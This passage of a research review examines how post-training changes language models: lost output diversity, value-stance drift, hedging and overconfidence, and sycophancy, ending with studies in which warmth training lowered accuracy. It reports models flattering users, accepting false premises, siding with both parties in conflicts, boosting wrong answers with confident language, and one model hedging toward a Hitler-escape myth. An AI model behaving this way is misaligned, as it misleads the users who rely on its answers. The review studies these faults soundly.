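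The researchers then tried to recover the tuned model's answers by prompting the base model. They compared each tuned answer with the closest of five base-model answers. With the best prompts, average similarity was 0.33 on the open-ended questions and 0.31 on the disputed ones, close to the 0.34 and 0.36 found when comparing two answers from the tuned model with each other.

But the best prompts included GPT-4's summary of the tuned model's answer to the same question, so the prompt gave the base model much of the content. The comparison also set the best of five attempts against an average, and shared vocabulary is only a rough measure of shared claims. The experiment is good evidence that the base model could write such answers when told what to cover, but weaker evidence that it would have chosen the same content. Lake and colleagues tested only English questions and models with up to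 7 billion parameters.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much variety the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models lost at each training stage. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and used software to estimate how much the answers differed in meaning. For the Think model, which reasons at length before answering, they compared only the final answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

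| Model | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |

DPO removed much more variety from the Instruct model, apparently because more variety remained after instruction tuning. Vocabulary did not narrow in the same way. When the Think model wrote stories, its wording was more varied than the base model's, but the stories were more alike in meaning. If tuning fixed the style and left the content alone, we would expect the opposite.

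Lake and colleagues' harmless explanation fits some tasks better than others. Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements on correct answers only, to separate the removal of errors from a real narrowing. Real narrowing accounted for 38% of the lost variety on a set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions.

Measured with a program that detects contradictions, the Instruct model's answers to questions about values had converged in stance as well as form. A model that always presented both sides would show the same pattern, so Olmo had not necessarily settled on one side.

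### How much information tuning adds

Critics of the hypothesis have mostly argued that tuning also improves a model's abilities. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained base models on increasing numbers of examples for tasks such as mathematics and coding. Formatting errors largely stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling with more examples. The researchers concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

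They also found a weakness in preference comparisons, the kind of evidence LIMA had relied on. A Llama 3 8B model trained on LIMA's 1,000 general examples solved 14.7% of a set of school mathematics problems, while one trained on 1,000 mathematics examples solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers in 84.4% of cases and the more accurate model's in 0.24%. A model can therefore win most comparisons by sounding like an assistant, even when most of its answers are wrong.

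In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of tuning is superficial. They trained Llama 2 base models to imitate the tuned versions by changing only the output layer, which converts the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token.

Retraining the output layer recovered on average 58% of the gain in mathematics, 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA (a test of factual accuracy), and all of the gain in avoiding toxic and harmful answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that tuning is largely but not entirely superficial. But a change that is superficial by their definition can have a large effect on content. In the 7-billion-parameter model, retraining that one layer raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 34% to 66%.

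Part of the dispute arises because the hypothesis never defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restate it in terms of program length. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

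Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise require a very long program need only a short one if the program can use a base model. The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra weights. Program length therefore gives a common scale for LIMA's evidence from small datasets and Lin and colleagues' evidence from prompts. Nobody can calculate the shortest possible length, so the researchers report the shortest programs they found, and shorter ones may exist.

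Some of these programs were very short. Without help, none of the tested base models solved more than 30% of the school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the Olmo 3 32B base model's score to 72.2%, and one of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared base models with finished ones. The Olmo 3 7B base model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score, whereas the finished model hardly improved with programs longer than about 10,000 bits. On this measure, tuning makes an ability much easier to use. Some of the effect may arise because the finished models' training included data from the same mathematics benchmark.

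This definition helps reconcile the hypothesis with Raghavendra and colleagues' results because it includes the target score. A few hundred bytes of information can produce most of the improvement, while the last few points may require far more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also reject Chen and colleagues' definition. They found that retraining the output layer gave neither short programs nor high scores, and they see no reason why superficial changes should be confined to that layer.

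Task complexity measures how much information it takes to change a model, which can be very different from how much the model's answers change. The instruction "Always agree with the user." is only 216 bits of plain text, but adding it to an assistant's prompt could reverse the assistant's reply to every user who had made a mistake.

### Which stage changes a model's stances

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested whether tuning preserves the opinions a model expresses by comparing its answers before and after each stage. They took four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3. They instruction-tuned these on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, or Alpaca, a set of tasks and answers written by a model. Then they applied PPO, DPO or SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model,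 using preferences from UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF.

To measure stance, the researchers asked the models 550 questions that called for a value judgement, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. The models answered each question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities for each topic. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

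Instruction tuning changed the models' stances quickly. On immigration, tuning on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral stances by 38 percentage points, and the share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Tuning on Alpaca hardly changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 15 points. These changes matched the training data, in which about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive, although neither dataset was meant to teach opinions.

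Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference tuning then caused "minimal to no value drift". Their UltraFeedback figures, shown here in percentage points, are less clear-cut.

| Topic | Change in neutral share (PPO / DPO / SimPO) | Change in support (PPO / DPO / SimPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −5 / −13 / −10 | +5 / +7 / +11 |
| Immigration | −10 / −12 / −17 | +11 / +2 / +18 |
| Climate change | −18 / −10 / −24 | +20 / +1 / +27 |

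The neutral share fell in all nine cases. Most of the drops were much smaller than WildChat's 38 points, but several were as large as Alpaca's 15-point effect on immigration, which the researchers treat as a real change. A fairer summary is that preference tuning usually affected stance less than instruction tuning did, but still made the answers less neutral.

The researchers suspected that the preference data limited the drift. In both datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances and differed more in length, tone or writing style. To test this, they had a model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then used these pairs to train models to prefer one side.

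When supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised the smaller Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15, while PPO left it unchanged. PPO's penalty for departing from the reference model seems to have prevented a shift, since a lower penalty allowed more drift. When opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition, because the instruction-tuned model had rarely opposed immigration. Preference tuning can therefore change a model's opinions substantially, but how much depends on the data, the method and the model's earlier training.

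Some evidence suggests that instruction tuning also has more influence than later training stages in much larger models. In 2026 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash instruction tuning only, then compared them with the released versions, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two versions of each model had similar rates of unnecessary refusals, unsafe answers and cheating on programming tasks. The team cautions that other model families may differ. Similar rates also don't establish that individual answers stayed the same, because two models can refuse different requests at the same rate.

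Raters might also pass on their opinions indirectly, through judgements about neutral subjects. Small DPO experiments tested this with four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with only half a billion parameters. Each copy learned from about 600 preference pairs judged by raters in either the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico. The American and British copies differed slightly but reliably on 3 of 22 style features, including how often they used colons and question marks. On international survey questions, no copy reliably matched opinion in its raters' country better than opinion elsewhere.

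The experiments used so little data and such a small model that they could easily have missed a transfer of opinions. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) describes larger experiments with raters from different demographic groups and seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, but these measured toxicity and emotional awareness rather than the models' opinions.

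## Hedges, certainty and face-saving in tuned models

Tests of stance, such as those by Bhatia and colleagues, record which side an answer takes but not how firmly it takes it. A model could give the same answers after tuning but assert them more or less firmly. Such a change would affect both register and content. Deleting "perhaps" from "Perhaps the meeting is on Tuesday" makes the sentence slightly less conversational and turns a guess into an assertion.

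### Confident by default

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024; a different group from the one that built LIMA) was an early large study of hedges and boosters in assistants' answers. The study tested nine tuned models in 2023: three from OpenAI, three sizes of Llama 2 and three versions of Anthropic's Claude. Each model answered 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, under 49 prompts. One prompt only posed the question, eight asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the other 40 asked the model to say how certain it was.

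To find the markers, the researchers read the answers, wrote search patterns for the expressions they noticed, and checked random samples of 100 by hand. They repeated this six times, until the patterns were more than 90% accurate. The final list had 105 hedges, such as "I'm not sure", and 76 boosters, such as "I'm 100% certain".

When the prompt only posed the question, at most about 5% of answers contained any marker; the rest were plain statements like "The answer is (A)". When the prompt asked for a level of certainty, about 65% of answers included a marker, and six of the nine models used boosters significantly more often than hedges. Answers with a booster were wrong 47% of the time and those with a hedge 68% of the time, compared with 75% for random guessing. The markers therefore carried some information about accuracy, but a reader who believed "I'm certain" would have been misled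 almost half the time.

### How readers take a plain answer

Zhou and colleagues then tested how people interpret these markers. Twenty-five Americans saw hard questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of a reply from a fictional AI called Marvin, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. They relied on Marvin 89% of the time when the opening was boosted, 86% when it was plain and 10% when it was hedged.

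A plain statement therefore sounded about as certain as a boosted one. Removing "I'm not sure" from an answer affects how certain it sounds to readers much more than adding a booster such as "I'm sure" does. A model can come to sound overconfident just by dropping its hedges, even if it uses no boosters.

In further experiments, new groups of 25 people saw Marvin's whole answer in each of 50 rounds and learned afterwards whether they had chosen correctly. When Marvin boosted only correct answers and hedged only wrong ones, participants chose correctly 97% of the time. For a second group, Marvin boosted five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. This group chose correctly 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% in the remaining 30, even though Marvin's markers were reliable again. A third group saw five correct answers with needless hedges. They did worse at first, at 66%, but recovered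 to 98%. The groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove careless ones, but the results suggest that boosting wrong answers harms people's choices for longer than hedging correct ones.

### Where the preference for certainty came from

To find the source of the pattern, Zhou and colleagues compared three OpenAI models that they classify as a base model (davinci), an instruction-tuned model (text-davinci-002) and an RLHF model (text-davinci-003). The first two used more hedges than boosters, while the RLHF model used more boosters than hedges. The base and tuned versions of Llama 2 showed the same reversal. The OpenAI comparison suggests that the reversal comes from preference tuning rather than instruction tuning, but OpenAI published too little about these models to rule out other differences between them.

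The researchers also gave a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project questions about capital cities, each followed by one of 30 common openings.

| Opening | Average reward | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | 86% |
| Booster | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedge | −1.86 | 10% |

A model trained on this reward would score highest by using no markers. If a prompt forced it to use one, a booster would lower its reward less than a hedge would. The tuned models followed this pattern, giving plain answers by default and favoring boosters over hedges when prompted to use a marker.

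The raters' preferences were much milder than the reward model's. In the four datasets behind the reward model, hedges appeared in 4.47% of preferred texts and 5.02% of rejected ones, and boosters in 2.72% and 2.95%. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than boosted ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty. Yet under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model's scores imply that a boosted opening would be preferred to a hedged one 94% of the time. As with length, a reward model may have amplified a slight preference.

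Two things weaken this account. The reward model scored openings with no answer attached, so the gap might be smaller for complete answers. Raters may also have rejected hedged texts for being inaccurate, since hedged answers were wrong more often in the study's tests. Comparing hedged and plain texts of equal accuracy would show whether raters object to the hedge itself, but the researchers did not do this.

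### Whether tuning distorts a model's confidence

An assistant can sound too sure because its internal confidence (the probability it gives to an answer) is too high, or because its words express more confidence than it has. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability should be right.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theory of why base models are often calibrated. Training a model to predict text should produce calibrated probabilities for the meanings of its answers, as long as the model can predict the likely distribution of those answers from the question alone. The theory also covers instruction tuning, which uses the same objective. It does not cover RLHF, DPO or RLVR, though it does not imply that these methods must destroy calibration.

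The formula for an ideally tuned model shows how tuning can make a model overconfident even when raters don't reward confidence. Suppose a calibrated reference model is choosing between two cities as a country's capital and gives the more familiar name a probability of 60%, which is how often the more familiar name is right on questions like this. If raters cannot check the answer and give the familiar name one extra point of reward, tuning with a β of 0.5 raises its probability to 92%, but it is still right only 60% of the time.

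*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared supervised learning, reinforcement learning and DPO by training a small Qwen model on the same data with each method. Supervised learning produced well-calibrated confidence, while the other two made calibration worse. Each DPO pair set the correct label as the preferred answer over a random wrong label or, in two of the tasks, no answer. Raters' taste for confident prose therefore cannot explain the result. The penalty for diverging from the reference model was weak (β = 0.05), and a stronger one might have reduced the harm to calibration.

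*BaseCal* (2026) also reports overconfidence after base training, based on trivia questions given to several model families, including Olmo 2 checkpoints from successive training stages. Its remedy uses signals from the base model, so developers who keep that model can use it to correct the tuned model's confidence.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracked confident errors in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 through instruction tuning, DPO and RLVR. After RLVR, 3.83% of the model's answers were confident errors, which was 13.7 times the base model's rate and 37% higher than the rate after DPO. These ratios imply rates of roughly 0.3% for the base model and 2.8% after DPO, so most of the rise came before RLVR. But a model that becomes more confident in all its answers, including correct ones, will also make more confident errors, so this rate alone does not measure calibration.

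For models that reason before answering, whether tuning seems to harm calibration depends on when confidence is measured. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that a model trained with reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it began to reason. After reasoning, however, its confidence was the most useful of the methods compared for picking out reliable answers.

Developers can also ask a model to state its confidence as a number. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier findings that tuned models' stated confidence is better calibrated than their internal probabilities, though still often too high. Reinforcement learning that takes stated confidence into account does not easily fix this. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a model trained this way had a 39.1%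 lower success rate on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower. Supervised training on suitable confidence levels before reinforcement learning improved the results of all five reinforcement-learning methods tested.

Overconfidence may persist partly because developers seldom measure it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer. On a question with four options, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance. Training models to raise these scores encourages confident guessing, whatever raters prefer.

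### Whether a hedge means the same thing each time

Even a model with well-calibrated internal confidence might express it with the wrong hedges. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to see whether each used a given marker consistently for the same level of confidence. A model that always used "perhaps" when it was nearly certain would confuse people at first, but they could learn to interpret the word.

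The researchers estimated confidence by asking the model each question repeatedly. If two of ten new answers contradict a sentence, the model's confidence in that sentence is 0.8. A marker's internal confidence is the average for all the sentences that contain it. If a model writes "I think" in four sentences with confidences of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the internal confidence of "I think" is 0.8. The researchers calculated these averages on one set of questions and then checked how well the averages predicted the model's confidence on other questions.

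Within the same dataset, the predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average. Across the 11 datasets, which covered different subjects and formats, the average error was 0.12 to 0.29. For GPT-5, the average error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a phrase that stood for 80% confidence on one task could easily stand for about 55% on another. Different markers also had similar values within a task, so a reader could learn little from a model's choice between them.

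Most models ranked their markers in a similar order from one task to the next, but often only because sentences without a hedge ranked consistently high. For Qwen3-32B, the average correlation between rankings was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 0.86 to 0.39. These models reliably distinguish mainly between hedging and not hedging, so a model that stops hedging loses its most dependable signal. That distinction also mattered most to the readers in the Marvin experiment.

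The study does not show how often current assistants hedge unprompted, because every model had instructions to use a marker when uncertain. Repeated agreement also does not establish accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong answer ten times. Liu and Cohan tested only tuned models and left the comparison between instruction tuning and RLHF to future work.

### Saving the user's face

Assistants use far more indirect language when they give personal advice. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied politeness theory's idea of face to such advice and defined social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's self-image. The expanded version, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested 11 tuned models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators at least 83% of the time.

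The table compares the models with people who had answered the same 3,027 requests for advice.

| Behaviour | What counts | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Reassuring the user that their feelings or views are right | 72% | 22% |
| Indirectness | Hedging or making vague suggestions instead of giving clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Framing | Accepting the assumptions in the question without challenge | 88% | 60% |

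To measure a fourth behaviour, moral sycophancy, the researchers took 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum and had GPT-4o rewrite each from the other party's point of view. In 48% of cases, on average, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong. No consistent moral view could produce both verdicts, so the problem involves the content of the answers and cannot be explained by tone alone.

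Much of the human advice used as a baseline came from strangers online, who may be blunter than a friend or a counsellor, so a gap of 63 percentage points in indirectness does not mean that the models were indirect 63 points too often. Cheng and colleagues tested no base models, so their comparison with people cannot show what tuning changed.

Their test of preference data addresses that question more directly. They labelled pairs of answers to 1,445 requests for advice from three datasets, and 10,000 randomly chosen pairs from HH-RLHF.

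| Behaviour | Advice: preferred answers | Advice: rejected answers | HH-RLHF: preferred answers | HH-RLHF: rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and indirectness are small but statistically reliable, while the differences in framing are not statistically reliable. Cheng and colleagues had earlier classed validation and indirect language as expression and framing as content. By that classification, raters rewarded a gentler manner but neither rewarded nor punished responses that failed to question the user's assumptions. Expression and content overlap, however, because a vague suggestion can leave out advice that a clear one would give.

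Cheng and colleagues also used DPO to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model less sycophantic, training separate versions against different behaviours. When asked for advice, the original model was indirect 73 percentage points more often than people, while the version trained to be direct was indirect 4 points less often than people. But the more direct version was no more likely to find fault with the user. It told both sides of a conflict that they were not in the wrong in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for the original model. Training a version not to accept users' premises hardly changed how often it accepted them, so directness was easier to change than acceptance of a premise.

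### Which parts of sycophancy people dislike

Raters may not see a failure of content as a fault. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* asked people to read conversations between a user and a chatbot and describe the chatbot. Their ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. The table shows how each group correlated with two other judgements in the second and third studies, which together had 586 participants.

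| Facet | Correlation with trust | Correlation with perceived empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01 and 0.02 | 0.34 and 0.34 |
| Obsequiousness | −0.26 and −0.34 | 0.09 and −0.06 |
| Excitement | 0.24 and 0.25 | 0.45 and 0.45 |

People trusted enthusiastic chatbots and distrusted flattering ones. They trusted chatbots that agreed uncritically no more or less than others, but saw them as more empathetic. If raters of preference data react the same way, their choices will discourage obvious flattery but do little to discourage agreement with a user who is wrong. These findings are correlations from people who read somebody else's conversation, and people may judge flattery differently when they receive it. The Decoder reports later experiments by Cheng's team, with 2,405 participants, in which people consistently preferred sycophantic models.

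In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) showed participants replies that ranged from critical to effusive. Trust and perceived competence rose with validation up to a point and then fell, so rewarding moderate warmth need not mean rewarding ever more of it.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* initially included hedging among nine possible facets of sycophancy, but none of its final eight items measures it. *ELEPHANT* counts indirectness as sycophantic. The two papers differ partly because people hedge for different reasons.

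### Tact, doubt and evasion

A hedge can express doubt, show tact, or be evasive, when the speaker could make a claim but avoids committing to it. Suppose a user's draft invitation says "Wednesday 3 March 2026", but that date is a Tuesday, and an assistant replies, "That date may not be a Wednesday." The assistant may be unsure of the day, softening the correction, or avoiding a claim it could make.

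| Kind of hedge | If someone neutrally asks for the weekday several times | If the user replies, "So is it wrong?" |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | The answers vary | "I'm not sure. It could be a Tuesday." |
| Tact | Always Tuesday | "Yes, it's a Tuesday." |
| Evasion | Always Tuesday | "It's always best to check a calendar." |

Hedges that express doubt, show tact or evade a claim need different treatment. Removing an expression of doubt overstates the model's confidence. Removing a tactful hedge changes how the claim is expressed and makes it easier to understand. Removing "may" from an evasive answer achieves little unless the model also states the claim it left out.

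Counting hedges does not show how many express doubt, how many are tactful and how many are evasive. Suppose 100 answers contain 20 hedges before tuning, of which 12 express doubt, 6 are tactful and 2 are evasive. After tuning there are still 20, but 4 express doubt, 10 are tactful and 6 are evasive. The count is the same, although readers have lost most of the warnings about uncertain claims. *ELEPHANT*'s label has a similar limitation because it combines hedging, vague suggestions and deference. Cheng and colleagues found "might help" in 18% of the models' answers to requests for advice. The phrase may be polite, but it may also be accurate, since nobody can be sure a suggestion will work for a stranger.

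Reading hedges in context helps distinguish doubt from tact. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, two people examined 100 samples of models' reasoning about moral conflicts and judged whether any re-checking was genuine or "surface hedging without substantive reconsideration". They agreed on 89.5% of these quality judgements. But distinguishing doubt from tact also requires evidence that readers can't get from the text alone, namely what the model answers when it has no listener to protect.

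### Facts and opinions

Zhou's group found that raters disfavoured hedges and that RLHF models preferred boosters on factual questions, while Cheng's found that raters preferred indirect answers to requests for advice. These findings suggest that tuning might reduce hedging on factual questions while increasing it on matters of opinion. "I'm not sure" seems like a failure to someone who asks for a capital city, but someone who asks whether to leave a partner may find a direct instruction presumptuous.

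The preference data do not fully fit this explanation. Both groups analysed HH-RLHF, although Zhou's group pooled it with three other datasets. Cheng's group found a preference for indirect answers in a random sample of HH-RLHF, not just in requests for advice. Zhou's group used search patterns to find explicit hedges, which appeared in about 5% of texts, while Cheng's group used a broader definition of indirectness, which covered more than 40% of the answers in HH-RLHF. Raters may dislike "I'm not sure" and like "you might consider" on any subject, in which case the kind of hedge matters more than the topic.

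Tests of tuned models also give mixed results. Lake and colleagues found both-sides answers, which supports the idea that tuning makes models less committed on matters of opinion. But in Bhatia and colleagues' stage-by-stage tests, most of the neutrality came from instruction tuning, and preference tuning then reduced it. On factual matters, Ming and colleagues found extra uses of "could" in biomedical abstracts, which would suggest more hedging, though these uses may not be hedges.

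The evidence that tuned models hedge less on facts is reasonably good for the 2023 models that Zhou's group tested, but it does not extend to every kind of factual writing. The evidence that preference tuning itself increases hedging on opinions is weaker. Raters' choices suggest that it does, but the only comparison between training stages found the opposite.

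## Experiments that train a model to change only its tone

Researchers can separate tone from content by changing only the tone of the answers a model learns from, then checking whether its claims change too. Raters' choices and comparisons between training stages cannot fully separate the two, because both vary at once. If warmth and agreement go together in human language, as politeness theory suggests, a model trained only to sound warmer should also agree more often with users who are wrong. Two groups have run such experiments and found that models became less accurate, but they disagree about whether warmth was the cause.

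### Five warmer models

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats donated by ChatGPT users, and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 of ChatGPT's answers in a warmer tone. The instructions were to keep the exact meaning and factual accuracy while using empathy, contractions, an inclusive "we" and validation of the user's feelings. Validation is a borderline case, because telling users that their worries make sense makes a claim as well as setting a tone. The researchers compared 50 of the rewritten answers with the originals to check that the content was unchanged.

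The researchers then trained five assistants to imitate the warm answers: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. Before and after this training, they tested every model on 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exams), and on 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o graded the answers.

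Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise, adjusted for differences between models and tests, was 7.43 points. When the researchers asked the warm Mistral model whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina, it gave a friendly, hedged answer that wrongly suggested he escaped. It replied that many people believe he "did indeed escape", though without definitive proof.

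The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, for example by writing "I'm feeling down about everything lately." It narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

When users stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The warm models also made more errors when users stated no belief. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that gap as 7.6 points. Only about 3.4 of the 11 points therefore reflect a greater tendency to follow the user's mistake.

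### How large the effect was

In the abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues say errors rose by 10 to 30 points, although their average is 7.43. The earlier version helps explain the difference because it lists the results for every model and type of message. The table shows some of these results as rises in error rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Plain question | User is sad | User states a false belief | Both |
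|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The rise reached 10 points in only about a third of the combinations of model and message, and most of those involved Mistral Small or Qwen 32B. The range of 10 to 30 points therefore describes the larger effects, while 7.43 points is a better estimate of the effect of warmth training on a typical model answering an ordinary question.

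Sadness also affected the models unevenly. It greatly widened the gap for the two Llama models and Qwen but narrowed it for Mistral Small and GPT-4o, so the average of 11.9 points combines models that became much less accurate with sad users and models that did not.

### Checks on the cause

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the warm models scored within about three points of the originals, except for Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Most of the warm models had evidently kept their knowledge but used it less reliably when answering in their own words.

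Length did not explain the result either. The warm models' answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. But after adjusting for length, the researchers still found that errors rose by 6.99 points.

Refusals complicate the medical results. Each of the original Llama models declined to answer more than 600 of about 14,000 medical prompts, while their warm versions declined about 50. The researchers excluded refusals from the error rates for this test. The warm models were therefore scored on some questions that the originals had declined, which may have been harder, and the error rates do not show the drop in refusals.

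In the most important check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with cold answers that were direct, concise and unemotional. The effect of this training ranged from raising error rates by 3 points to lowering them by 13, and the cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones.

This comparison is good evidence that training a model on warm rather than cold answers affects its accuracy. It does not show how much of the loss came from warmth, because cold training also changes the model's tone. On plain questions, Llama 70B's accuracy fell 4.8 points after warm training and rose 7.1 points after cold training. Training on neutral answers could have left its accuracy anywhere in that 12-point range.

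### A reply with a neutral control

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added the missing neutral condition in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They assembled a larger set of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations and used three models with about 8 billion parameters each. They trained one version of each model on ChatGPT's original answers, another on warm rewrites, and a third on "adaptive" rewrites whose tone depended on the request. The table gives scores in per cent.

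| Test | Model | Before training | Original answers | Warm answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| | Qwen3 | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| | Qwen3 | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 49 | 35 | 44 |
| MedQA | Llama 3.1 | 59 | 57 | 56 |
| | Qwen3 | 66 | 63 | 62 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 68 | 58 | 59 |

Averaged over these nine comparisons, training on the original answers lowered performance by 6.3 points and training on the warm ones lowered it by 5.9. Both losses are similar in size to those that Ibrahim and colleagues attributed to warmth, but the loss from the original answers occurred without any change of tone in the data.

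Shi and colleagues blame distribution shift, meaning that the training data differed from the test material. ShareGPT consists largely of long conversations on mixed subjects, while the tests consist of single questions with definite answers. They write in their abstract that "Warmth is not the root cause, the distribution shift is", but in their discussion of the results they attribute the losses to both the data and the choice of tone. The second explanation fits the evidence better, since the warm models did worse than the neutral ones on TriviaQA in two of the three model families.

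### Why the two controls disagree

Shi and colleagues used unaltered answers as the control for warm ones, so their experiment measures what warmth adds to the effect of training on ShareGPT. Ibrahim and colleagues instead compared warm answers with cold ones, which tests whether tone matters at all. Tone could matter even if a warm style did no more harm than the original wording, because a cold style might protect accuracy.

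Shi and colleagues also trained their models more heavily. They made one pass through 15,870 conversations, while Ibrahim and colleagues tested their models after two passes through 1,617. Counting repeats, Shi's models saw about five times as many conversations, and their learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was twice that of Ibrahim's open models. Heavier training gives a model more opportunity to lose unrelated skills, which could hide a smaller effect of tone.

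The original answers are not a perfect neutral control either. They came from ChatGPT in 2023 or earlier, so the newer models were learning to imitate an older one. A language model had reworded the warm answers, which may have improved them in other ways. Neutral paraphrases by that same model would have been a closer match.

Model size may matter too. Shi and colleagues tested only small models, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o. Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B, the only model they share, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not run the cold control on it. That model was the only one of theirs whose MMLU score fell much, which suggests that small models are more vulnerable to side effects of training.

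Finally, the two studies tested different behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues graded free-text answers, while Shi and colleagues mostly used multiple-choice questions or required an exact match. Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test asked about philosophy, politics and research opinions, where the user's view need not be false. It therefore did not repeat Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment on false beliefs, which is the most direct evidence that warmth changes what a model claims. The test also had little room to show an increase in agreement, because Llama disagreed with the user only 3.7% of the time even before training.

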